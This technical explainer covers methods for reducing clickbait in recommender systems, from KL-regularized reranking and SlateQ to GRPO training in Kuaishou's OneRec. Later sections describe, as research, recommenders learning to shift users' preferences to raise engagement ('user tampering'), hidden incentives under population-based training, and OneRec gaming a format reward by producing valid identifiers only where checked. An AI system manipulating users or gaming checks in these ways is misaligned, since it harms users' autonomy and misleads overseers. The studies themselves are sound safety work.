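The average clickbait score of a recommendation falls from 0.56 to 0.34. A system that sorts articles instead of drawing them at random can rank them by $\ln p(a)+r(a)/\beta$ without computing $Z$.

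If Seznam's ranking scores are treated as the old probabilities, its multiplier has the same structure, and multiplying by $f(c)$ is equivalent to using a reward of $\beta\ln f(c)$. This reward drops steeply between clickbait scores of 0.1 and 0.5 and hardly changes above 0.5. Relative to a title scored 0.1, Seznam's factor weights a title scored 0.5 at 0.43 and one scored 0.9 at 0.41. The reward in the table would weight them at 0.45 and 0.20.

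Even the S-shaped curve can come from a KL penalty. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study similar corrections on Instagram, using a switch adjustable anywhere between off and on. Turning it up earns a reward proportional to how far an item exceeds a threshold, while the KL penalty pulls the switch towards the halfway point. They prove that the best setting is a sigmoid function of that excess. In Seznam's formula, such a switch would control how much of the removable 60% of the score an article keeps, with the threshold at a clickbait score of 0.3.

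### The other direction of the KL penalty

Seznam's actor-critic method puts the old model first in the KL divergence, which changes the formula. The quantity that must be equal for every article is now $r(a)+\beta\,p(a)/q(a)$. Calling that shared value $\lambda$ gives

$$q(a)=\frac{\beta\,p(a)}{\lambda-r(a)}$$

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) derives both formulas and shows that the search method of the board-game program AlphaZero approximates the second. $\lambda$ has no simple expression, but *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that Newton's method, a standard numerical equation solver, finds it efficiently.

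For the three articles in the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.139 and the new probabilities are 0.24, 0.34 and 0.42. These are close to the earlier 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, but the two formulas diverge when the penalty is weak. With $\beta=0.1$, the first formula gives article A a probability of 0.07%, while the second gives it 6%. The first is therefore the better choice for an engineer who wants to remove almost all heavy clickbait.

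Blahut and colleagues do not say whether their penalty compares probabilities across articles or the chances of a click and no click on a single article. The second formula covers both cases. In the earlier reconstruction, a click has a reward of $\log\frac{1-c}{c}$ and no click has the negative of that reward. The formula then gives the same pCTRs as before, 0.068 for the honest title and 0.057 for the bait. A server could calculate them from the frozen ranker's pCTR and the clickbait score, without a critic or further training.

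### Applying a reward while the model is running

Kuaishou uses the exponential formula in this way for live streams. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* describes a generative recommender, which produces an item's identifier one code at a time, as a language model produces words. At each step the system keeps only the most promising partial identifiers (*beam search*). If an item's first code looks unlikely, the system drops the item immediately, so reordering the finished list cannot bring it back.

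The system therefore applies the reward at every step. A small additional network estimates the probability $\tilde r$ that an item starting with the codes chosen so far will get the desired response, such as a click. The system converts this to log-odds, $R=\ln\frac{\tilde r}{1-\tilde r}$, and ranks the possible next codes by $\ln P+R/\beta$, where $P$ is the generator's probability. Suppose one code has a probability of 0.30 and an estimated click rate of 5%, and another has 0.15 and 12%. With $\beta=1$ they score −4.15 and −3.89, so the second ranks higher. The formula gives the best choice for each step separately, which may not produce the best complete item.

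Estimating rewards for every possible code would take too long, so the live system scores a wide range of codes at the first step, when a mistake would exclude the most items. At later steps, it uses the generator's probabilities to narrow the choice and scores only the remaining codes.

An offline test compared guided decoding with DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both train the reward into the generator. GRPO does this by comparing the rewards of several outputs for the same user. A separate ranking model estimated how likely users were to click the generated items. Its estimate rose by 0.97% with DPO, 1.95% with GRPO and 3.23% with guided decoding. In 82.66% of cases, the unmodified generator's list of 604 candidates contained the item the user chose. This share fell to 82.09% with DPO, 82.33% with GRPO and 82.29% with guided decoding. Guided decoding raised the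 reward more than GRPO with about the same loss of accuracy, and engineers could change its strength or goal without retraining the generator.

In a two-week A/B test, guided decoding raised click-through rate by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. The live system used clicks as its reward, so the test doesn't show that the method reduces clickbait. To target clickbait, engineers would have to replace the click estimate with a clickbait penalty or predicted satisfaction. They would also have to tune $\beta$, which controls the strength of the guidance. On public shopping data, accuracy was highest at moderate values of $\beta$, because a small $\beta$ let the reward override the user preferences the generator had learned.

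### Removing the appeal of the title

Seznam's multiplier needs a clickbait classifier. An earlier correction by Wang and colleagues, first posted in 2020 and published in 2021, uses only clicks and item features. It estimates the score an item would get if users knew only its title, then subtracts that from the item's score.

Their model makes two predictions for user $u$. $Y_{u,i}$ uses all of item $i$'s features, and $Y_{u,e}$ uses only those visible before the click. Training fits the product $Y_{u,i}\,\sigma(Y_{u,e})$ to the click data, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and also fits the second prediction on its own. To imagine an item with nothing but a title, the system replaces $Y_{u,i}$ with $c_u$, the user's average score over all items. The corrected score is

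$$Y_{u,i}\,\sigma(Y_{u,e})-c_u\,\sigma(Y_{u,e})=(Y_{u,i}-c_u)\,\sigma(Y_{u,e})$$

An attractive title now helps an item only if the item as a whole scores above the user's average. If the item scores below average, an attractive title pushes it further down. Suppose the average is 2, a bait item scores 1.8 with a title factor of 0.9, and an honest item scores 2.4 with a factor of 0.6. Before the correction, the bait item leads by 1.62 to 1.44. Afterwards, the honest item leads by 0.24 to −0.18.

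Wang and colleagues tested the method offline on TikTok videos and on Adressa, a news-reading dataset. They counted only clicks with a sign of satisfaction, which meant a like, a favourite or a completed view on TikTok, and more than 30 seconds of reading on Adressa. The table shows how well each method ranked the items that received these clicks in its top ten (NDCG@10).

| Method | TikTok | Adressa |
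|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 0.0333 | 0.0817 |
| Training without title features | 0.0339 | 0.0780 |
| Training only on satisfied clicks | 0.0294 | 0.0799 |
| Re-ranking by each item's share of satisfied clicks | 0.0367 | 0.0831 |
| Subtracting the title's effect | 0.0370 | 0.0878 |

Both corrections made after training beat ordinary training. Training only on satisfied clicks did worse than ordinary training, probably because it discarded most of the TikTok clicks. Simple re-ranking almost matched the subtraction method on TikTok, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated each item's share of satisfied clicks from the whole dataset, including the test data. They did not run a live test. Later work has returned to changing the model itself. *Don't Click the Bait* (2024) trains a news recommender to compare titles with article abstracts, but examines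 the effect on clickbait only through case studies.

YouTube has deployed a related correction for a different bias. Users tend to give higher ratings to familiar content, so a model trained on ratings keeps recommending it. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for content that is equally familiar to the user. Engineers could do the same for clickbait by dividing an article's pCTR by the average for titles with a similar clickbait score. The size of the benefit at YouTube is unclear because the published confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. For example, the paper reports a rise of 0.83 percentage points in the share of watch time spent on new content, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.10.

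Chen and colleagues argue against removing such effects completely. A user who likes many posts still enjoys them, and some of a catchy title's appeal may also reflect real interest. On Instagram, they keep the original prediction and add a separately weighted term for how far it exceeds a baseline. One term compares the predicted chance that a user will share a post outside Instagram with that user's past sharing rate. Compared with using neither, the original prediction alone raised these shares by 31%, the new term alone by 44% and both together by 59%. Across six terms, using both outperformed using either one in 11 of 13 comparisons. However, the researchers did not retune the weights for the single-signal versions, and this favoured the combination. None of the terms concerned clickbait.

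These corrections are also quick to change. A new term on Instagram takes hours to release or withdraw. But their effects can fade as engineers adjust the rest of the formula. One term for viewing time raised the number of sessions by 0.066% at launch. About eight weeks later, adding it to the original prediction no longer had a significant effect on sessions, though it still increased viewing time. Seznam's multiplier might need rechecking too.

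### When a multiplier is not enough

A multiplier needs a reward for every candidate during ranking. Seznam's classifier provides one even for new articles, so the multiplier also solves the problem that led Seznam to try reinforcement learning. Satisfaction is harder to use as a reward, because a new article has no survey answers or reading times. A trained policy can apply what it learned from similar articles. Engineers can also train a separate model to predict the missing rewards and use its predictions in a multiplier, as Kuaishou does with clicks.

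The formula also assumes that an article's reward does not depend on what else is on the page. One teasing title among 20 might be harmless, but five could make the whole feed look low-quality. In principle the formula still works if each "action" is a complete page, but there are about $10^{49}$ ways to fill 20 ordered places from 300 candidates. Chen and colleagues use a partial remedy that needs little computation, comparing an item's prediction with those of the other candidates for the same page. This accounts for the available alternatives, but not for how the chosen items affect one another.

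Finally, a one-step reward leaves out the visits a platform loses later when clickbait drives people away. The exponential formula still applies if $r(a)$ includes the value of those visits, but a title classifier cannot estimate that value. Multi-step reinforcement learning is suited to estimating it from users' later behaviour.

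## Counting the later effects of a recommendation

Multi-step reinforcement learning credits each recommendation with what the user does afterwards, so it can penalise content that drives people away even if no classifier labels it as clickbait.

### How much the future has to count

Suppose a feed shows either bait or good content at every visit. Bait earns a reward of 1, and the user then has a 60% chance of making another visit. Good content earns 0.7, with a 90% chance of another visit. A user who returns is in the same position as before, so the value $V$ of always showing one kind of content is its reward $r$ plus the discounted value of a possible next visit. If $q$ is the chance of a return and $g$ is the discount factor from one visit to the next, then

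$$V=r+g\,q\,V,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\frac{r}{1-gq}$$

| Discount factor $g$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of bait, $1/(1-0.6g)$ | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| Value of good content, $0.7/(1-0.9g)$ | 0.70 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.68 |

Good content wins only when $g$ exceeds 0.625. A system with a discount factor of 0.5 does look ahead, but it still chooses bait.

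Engineers usually discount by elapsed time, so a visit next week counts for less than a visit tomorrow. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) used a discount factor of about 0.8 per day at Meta. With that factor, someone in the invented example who visits every second day would have a $g$ of 0.64, just enough for good content to win. For someone who visits every third day, $g$ would be 0.51 and bait would win. The same discount factor can therefore protect frequent visitors from bait but not occasional ones.

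The example also makes the effect on return visits unrealistically large. If a bait title lowered the chance of a return from 50% to 49.9%, the difference would reach twice its standard error only after about two million impressions of each title. A model can pool evidence from similar titles, but it still has to detect a small effect among the many other reasons people return or stay away.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, point out that when someone starts visiting more often, there is no way to know which recommendation was responsible. Rewarding only the return visits gives the system too little to learn from. They propose showing two histories of user behaviour to judges, who can be people or a program, and asking which is better. A model then learns to assign a reward to every step so that the history the judges prefer has the higher total. The recommender can learn from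 these rewards. In their example, though, the judges prefer the history in which a user becomes more active, so the learned reward still measures engagement.

### SlateQ and the value of a list

A feed shows several items at once, and the number of possible lists is far too large for a system to learn the value of each one. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, solved this problem for YouTube with a method called SlateQ. It rests on two assumptions. The user chooses at most one item from a list, and both the reward and the user's next state depend only on that choice. The value of showing list $A$ to a user in state $s$ is then an average over the possible choices:

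$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

$P(i\mid s,A)$ is the probability that the user chooses item $i$, where choosing nothing counts as one of the options. The platform can estimate this probability from its existing click predictions. $\bar Q(s,i)$ is the item's long-term value once the user has chosen it. The system therefore has to learn only one value per item and state.

To learn these values, SlateQ can use a standard method called SARSA. Suppose a user chooses item $i$, which brings reward $r$, and later sees a new list $A'$ in state $s'$. SARSA moves $\bar Q(s,i)$ towards

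$$r+\gamma\sum_{j\in A'}P(j\mid s',A')\,\bar Q(s',j)$$

*On-policy learning* estimates an item's value by assuming that the current policy will make all later recommendations. *Q-learning* instead assumes that the system will choose the best list every later time.

SARSA's assumption can undervalue good content, but often not by enough to change the decision. In the invented example with $g=0.8$, a feed that always shows bait has a value of 1.92. Showing good content once and then returning to bait is worth $0.7+0.8\times0.9\times1.92=2.08$. This is less than the 2.50 from always showing good content, but still more than 1.92, so the estimate favours the switch. SARSA can then raise the estimate further by learning from data collected under the new policy.

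How the system chooses a list also matters. Suppose bait attracts twice as many clicks as good content when the two appear together, and good content attracts as many as the option of choosing nothing. Let a click on bait be worth 1.92, a click on good content 2.50, and no click 0. To fill a list of two items, the simplest method multiplies each item's appeal by its value and takes the highest scores. Bait scores 3.84 and good content 2.50, so the method picks two bait items, for an expected value of 1.54. A *greedy* method, which recalculates after each choice, picks one of each, for a value of 1.59. The best list has two good items and a value of 1.67. Ie and colleagues show how to find the best list exactly with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, but this takes more computation. A system can therefore assign a lower value to a click on bait and still recommend bait,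 because bait draws clicks away from the other items in the list.

Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ in a simulation that resembles the clickbait problem. Simulated users can see a document's topic before choosing it but discover its quality only afterwards. They choose based on their interest in the topic, but their satisfaction depends only on quality. Each user starts with a hidden budget of 200 units of time, and reading a document uses about 4. The higher the document's quality, the less time it uses, so good documents make sessions longer. Of the 20 topics, 14 have below-average quality. At each step, the recommender picks 3 documents from 10 candidates.

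| Method | Engagement per session | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Immediate engagement only | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SlateQ with SARSA and the simplest list method | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning and the best list | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best version of SlateQ improved on random choice by more than twice as much as the short-sighted method did, and it chose noticeably better documents. Its advantage shrank but did not disappear when users scanned lists from top to bottom, which violated the model's assumptions. In another run, the simplest version of SlateQ improved on random choice by 6.3%. A system that learned a separate value for each of 1,140 kinds of list improved on it by 2.2% and took about six times as long to train as SlateQ.

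These results show that a system can learn to favour quality even when it is rewarded only for engagement. But the simulation makes this easy, because quality always prolongs a session and the recommender can observe quality directly. On a real platform, some clickbait also prolongs sessions, and the system has to infer quality from users' behaviour.

The researchers then ran a three-week test on YouTube's home page. They replaced the prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement, but kept the other predictions, the network design and the input data the same. Users in the test group spent significantly more time engaged per session. The test used SARSA and the simplest list method, so it did not include the version that performed best in the simulation. It also did not measure quality. SlateQ's second assumption makes it miss some of the harm of clickbait, because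 an irritating title that the user sees but does not click has no effect on the estimated value of the list.

### Longer horizons on other platforms

Xu and colleagues took a more cautious approach at Meta, where they could not risk a large change to a system that chooses advertisements by auction. The existing score $f(s,a)$ multiplies an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of a *conversion*, such as a purchase or subscription. The new system ranks items by

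$$(1-\alpha)\,f(s,a)+\alpha\,Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is a SARSA estimate of the conversions that will follow over about 15 days if the old policy makes all later choices. When a user has been away for 15 days, the system records the last interaction as final and gives it no future value. This is how a lost visitor lowers the estimated value of what came before.

If $Q$ is accurate, the new ranking cannot reduce long-term conversions. Whenever it picks a different item from the old ranking, that item has a lower $f$, so it must have a higher $Q$. The same argument works if $Q$ measures a clickbait reward or predicted satisfaction. But it guarantees an improvement only in what $Q$ measures, and it does not account for errors in $Q$.

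The test ran for six weeks with about 40 million users in each group, on a system that serves about two billion people a day. The researchers kept the contribution of $Q$ below 8% of the total score, yet conversions rose by 4–10%. Some of this gain may not come from counting later conversions, because the old score weighs each conversion by the advertiser's bid, while $Q$ counts all conversions equally, including immediate ones. A third group with $\gamma=0$ would have separated the two effects.

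Two platforms have since obtained similar estimates without reinforcement learning. They wait to see what users do after a recommendation, then train an ordinary model to predict it. The prediction reflects behaviour under the current policy, so it is close to what SARSA estimates over the same period. The prediction model is also easier to add to an existing ranker.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for early signs that rarely active users of Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, would become regular ones. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs. After the researchers adjusted for how many images people saw and how they usually behaved, more clicking than usual went with *less* sustained activity later, though clicks had seemed to be a good sign before the adjustment.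 The finding is a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat clicks as evidence of value.

They turned the signs into *downstream rewards*. One adds up the downloads and screenshots later in a session, with a discount for each further step. Another, similar to a bounce rate, penalises an image that a user opens and abandons almost at once without doing anything significant afterwards. The first version of this penalty used a one-second limit for everyone, which improved the overall figures for the home feed but hurt retention among less active users. Lowering the limit to half a second for that group solved the problem, so engineers who use bounces as a reward may need to set different limits for different users.

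*A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the time that users of the shopping app Taobao spend on other videos after the current one. The raw figure is misleading because only keen users reach the later positions in a feed, so videos shown there seem to lead to more viewing. The researchers therefore compared each video only with others from a similar position. In a separate measure, they counted later viewing only if it was linked to the original video, such as by the same author or category.

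Their third measure is how long a user watches the same author over seven days. It suits the clickbait problem best, because authors who trick viewers gain little if those viewers avoid them afterwards. But it also rewards authors who split a story into parts to bring viewers back.

| System | Reward | How far ahead | Live result | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Ie and colleagues) | Engagement | A fixed number of days | More engagement time | None |
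| Meta (Xu and colleagues) | Conversions | About 15 days | Conversions +4–10% | None |
| Pinterest (Wang and colleagues) | Later downloads and screenshots | Rest of the session | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% | None |
| Pinterest (Wang and colleagues) | Penalty for abandoned images | Rest of the session | Successful sessions +0.16%, time spent +0.35% | Fewer hides and reports |
| Taobao (Chen and colleagues) | Watch time with the same author | 7 days | Three-day return measure +0.21%, watch time +0.35% | Views of high-quality authors +4.03% |

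A "successful" session on Pinterest is one with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search. The evidence on quality is limited, and none of these results measures clickbait directly. Hides and reports show that some users were less annoyed, and Taobao's figure shows who made the videos, not whether viewers liked them. The Taobao result is still encouraging because watch time and return visits rose while total views fell by 0.5%, a change that a system maximising views would have rejected.

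### When the system changes the user

A recommender whose reward counts users' later behaviour can raise that reward by serving users better or by changing what they respond to. SlateQ's simulation allows both. Reading a document shifts a simulated user's interest in its topic, slightly more often upwards than downwards, so the recommender can gain by steering users towards high-quality topics. Few people would object to that, but the same calculation could favour steering users towards content that makes them click more readily.

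Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this risk by tracing how a recommendation can affect the reward. The intended route is direct, with a user clicking an article because it suits them. In the indirect route, which they call *user tampering*, an article changes the user's preferences, the new preferences change later clicks, and those clicks earn rewards. A system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to use both routes. They count a policy as exploiting user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations could not change preferences.

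They then built a simulation to see whether a standard algorithm would learn to do this. The system makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks left-wing articles 40% of the time and the others 10% of the time. Showing such a user right-wing articles makes them more likely to click left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

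A recommender can get more clicks by first shifting a user's views. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would get 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that rate to 75%, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Q-learning found such a strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter, and articles that matched their strengthened views for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not use the strategy on centrists, whose preferences could not be shifted this way. It also used the strategy on types of user that were not in its training data.

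A simple, less manipulative policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned almost as much reward as the manipulative one. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as a further cause for concern, because training kept producing the manipulative policy anyway. The small difference in reward also means that a platform might lose little engagement by ruling out manipulative policies.

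This simulation can show only that an algorithm will find an opportunity for manipulation if one exists. The researchers built that opportunity into the environment, which they describe as highly abstracted. Real recommenders observe much noisier behaviour and choose from far more than three sources. If the effect of one title on a return visit is hard to detect, the effect of one article on someone's opinions is probably even harder to detect.

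*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how recommenders collect rewards. Each click reflects what the user wants *at that moment*, so if a system changes the user's tastes, its later rewards depend on the new tastes. In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him one. Seeing it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each further theory it shows him. Over any period longer than two steps, the system earns the most reward by converting him.

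This conflicts with the remedy for clickbait. If doing nothing gives zero reward, converting Bob gives a total return of $-100+100g/(1-g)$ over an unlimited period, which is positive whenever the discount factor $g$ exceeds 0.5. In the earlier example, good content beat bait only when $g$ exceeded 0.625, so any discount factor high enough to make good content the better choice would also make converting Bob better than doing nothing. Both sets of numbers are invented, and others would give different thresholds, but there may be no discount factor that avoids both problems.

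A system trained on satisfaction surveys instead of clicks can still raise its scores by making people easier to satisfy. Judging everything by the user's original preferences does not help either. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, a system following that rule would keep recommending them and discourage him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

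### Ways to limit the incentive

The simplest safeguard is a short horizon. With $\gamma=0$, a system gets no credit for future behaviour and should have no incentive to change users, but it also ignores the future visits lost to clickbait. Pinterest compromises by counting rewards only until the end of a session. That is long enough to detect an abandoned image but leaves less time for the system to benefit from a gradual change in tastes. Taobao's seven-day horizon and Meta's fifteen-day horizon leave more time for the system to benefit from such a change.

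Even setting $\gamma=0$ does not guarantee that a program will ignore later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple game in which a program can "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting always earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A program that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and programs trained with a basic policy-gradient method and $\gamma=0$ almost always did.

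The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate received more reward over time and spread, so the population often learned to cooperate even though each program was still trained only on immediate reward. Q-learning with $\gamma=0$ also failed in three of five runs without this selection. The program seldom changed its behaviour, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and brought a better reward than defection, which mostly followed defection. Its learning rule wrongly credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one.

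Platforms do something similar to population-based training when they compare several rankers for weeks and keep the one with the best retention. Even if each ranker was trained only on immediate responses, this selection favours rankers that happen to make users easier to retain. A short training horizon therefore offers less protection against this effect if engineers choose among models by their long-term results.

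Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

Another option is to penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss earlier work on this approach and identify the main obstacle, which is that people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. A user who becomes interested in politics after an election should start to see more of it. A penalty on *all* change would discourage this, so the system has to estimate how preferences would have developed without its influence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing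 a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The first is often preferable.

Some influence is also deliberate. Another Pinterest reward doubles the training weight of images that users engage with outside their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest regards this as helping people find new uses for the platform, and many users may agree, but the system is still rewarded for widening people's tastes.

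These three papers support the claim of user tampering with theory and simulation. The live tests on YouTube, Meta, Pinterest and Taobao measured mainly what users did during the test, so they cannot show whether the recommendations changed users' preferences. Researchers could check this by giving both groups the same feed after an A/B test ends and comparing what they choose. If people who had used the long-horizon system then clicked on more sensational titles than the control group, the system would have changed their preferences.

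## Reinforcement learning in generative recommenders

Generative recommenders build an item's identifier one code at a time, so engineers can train them with reinforcement learning methods developed for language models, and many now do. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) lists examples from Taobao, Tmall, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou. Two of Kuaishou's systems use rewards relevant to clickbait. OneRec, which recommends short videos, lowers the reward for videos from content farms. HGenPush, which picks videos for push notifications, is rewarded for what people do after they click.

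### Semantic identifiers

Kuaishou's catalogue runs to billions of videos, too many for a network to have a separate output for each. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's OneRec team, describes how the system gives each video a *semantic identifier* made of three codes:

1. A network turns the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames into lists of numbers. Its training makes these lists similar for videos that appeal to the same people.
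2. A clustering algorithm sorts the videos into 8,192 clusters. The number of a video's cluster becomes its first code.
3. The algorithm subtracts the cluster's centre from the video's numbers and clusters the remainders, which gives the second code. Repeating this step gives the third.

If a single number, 7.3, described a video, the first code might stand for 7, the second for 0.25 and the third for 0.05. The probability of recommending video $o$ to user $u$ is then a product over its codes:

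$$\pi(o\mid u)=\pi(s^1\mid u)\,\pi(s^2\mid u,s^1)\,\pi(s^3\mid u,s^1,s^2)$$

A new video gets its codes from its content, so the model can recommend it before anyone has watched it. Similar videos share codes, so training on one video also affects the others. Lowering the probability of a first code makes the model less likely to recommend every video under that code. This helps when those videos are nearly identical clickbait, but it also suppresses any videos under the code that aren't clickbait.

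### Comparing samples within a group

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) needs no critic. For each user, the model generates a group of $G$ items and a reward function scores them. The advantage of item $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The group's average does the job of the critic's estimate, as *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains. Training then makes items with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

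This avoids the errors of a badly trained critic, but the formula has its own weaknesses. If all the items in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. According to *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), this happens in many groups because the generator picks a wrong code early, after which none of its items can earn the reward. The advantage also compares an item only with the rest of its group, so if every sampled video is bait, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage and training promotes it.

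The update uses the ratio $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(o_i\mid u)/\pi_{old}(o_i\mid u)$, which compares an item's current probability with its probability when the model generated the group. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where clip restricts the ratio to the given range. Once a good item has become $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, raising its probability further brings no gain. For an item with a negative advantage, however, the formula sets no upper limit on the ratio, and a very large ratio can destabilise training.

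OneRec therefore uses *early clipping*, which replaces $\pi_{old}$ with $\pi_\theta/(1+\epsilon+\delta)$ whenever the latter is larger, with $\delta$ set to 0.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the probability of a poor video has risen from 0.1% to 1%, early clipping reduces the ratio from 10 to 1.3. Training still lowers the video's probability, but only about an eighth as strongly as it would without early clipping.

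OneRec applies reinforcement learning to a random 1% of users, with 512 generated videos for each. It has no KL penalty. The team relies on simultaneous ordinary training on logged viewing to keep the model stable.

### A learned preference score

The team first used predicted viewing alone as the reward, which can lengthen viewing time but reduce the number of videos people watch. The main reward is the *P-Score*, which a network produces by combining several responses, including clicks, long views and likes. The network's training loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropy losses, one for each response $k$ with weight $w_k$, all using the same prediction $p$.

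According to the team, this gives each user a personal balance between the responses, unlike the old practice of adding up predictions with hand-set weights. The loss suggests otherwise. If $q_k$ is the probability that a particular user gives response $k$ to a particular video, the prediction with the smallest expected loss is

$$p=\frac{\sum_k w_kq_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This score is a weighted average of the response probabilities, with the same weights for everyone. It can also favour bait. Suppose clicks and long views are the only responses and have equal weights. A bait video with a 50% chance of a click and a 10% chance of a long view scores 0.30, while an honest video with a 30% chance of a click and a 25% chance of a long view scores 0.275.

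In live tests, training with the P-Score raised time spent in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. In a separate test against Kuaishou's existing multi-stage system, OneRec's own top choices changed time in the app by only 0.01% and reduced likes by 2.00%. When a reward model chose from OneRec's candidates instead, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%. Selecting after generation thus added about twice as much time as training with the P-Score did. Chen and colleagues conclude that OneRec works best as a source of candidates for another model to choose from.

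### When the model stops naming real videos

OneRec identifies each video by three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. This allows about 550 billion combinations, most of which belong to no video. OneRec had learned to produce mostly valid identifiers before reinforcement learning, but afterwards more than half of its outputs matched no video.

The team attributes this to a *squeezing effect* of negative advantages. When training lowers one code's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the code that was already most likely. The invented example below shows one large update (a step of size 2 on the network's raw outputs) that penalises the second code.

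| Code | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely valid code | 70% | 94.7% |
| Penalised valid code | 20% | 1.3% |
| Another valid code | 9% | 3.6% |
| Invalid code | 1% | 0.3% |

The third code loses more than half its probability even though nothing penalised it. The penalised code goes from 20 times as likely as the invalid one to only four times. After many such updates, the model barely distinguishes valid codes from invalid ones, which matters when it has to list hundreds of candidates.

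The team fixed this with a *format reward*. They picked 5 of every 128 generated identifiers and gave the valid ones an advantage of 1. They ignored the invalid ones, since penalising those would have caused more squeezing. When the team picked the five most likely identifiers, these soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. The model had learned to be correct only on the identifiers that were checked for the reward. When the five were picked at random, overall validity rose to 95%. Time in the app rose by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%.

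Other systems have had similar problems. *GenRec* (2026) reports that plain GRPO raised HaR, apparently the rate of hallucinated items, from 4.96% to 6.03% in a recommender at the Chinese retailer JD. A version that also kept ordinary training on logged data reduced it to 2.68%. At Kuaishou, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, restored the KL penalty for the part of their model that learns from watch time. When they removed the penalty, both the share of valid identifiers and the accuracy of the candidates collapsed.

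### The content-farm reward

Content farms make up a significant share of Kuaishou's creators. They mostly post clips and reworked copies of existing videos, and the quality varies. When OneRec ran without proper filtering of its output, farm videos took up a significantly larger share of impressions. The team responded by setting a target share $f$. Whenever farm videos exceed it, their P-Score $r_i$ is multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

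$$r_i'=\begin{cases}\alpha\,r_i & \text{if video } i \text{ comes from a content farm}\\ r_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because GRPO compares videos within a group, a moderate cut can reverse the direction of training. In this made-up group of four videos, $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Video | Original reward | Advantage | New reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm video | 0.8 | +1.39 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
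| Second video | 0.6 | +0.28 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| Third video | 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Fourth video | 0.3 | −1.39 | 0.3 | −1.34 |

The average reward falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the farm video's reward is now below it. Training now makes the farm video less likely instead of more likely, and the third video more likely instead of less likely. Any $\alpha$ below about 0.58 would make the farm video less likely in this example.

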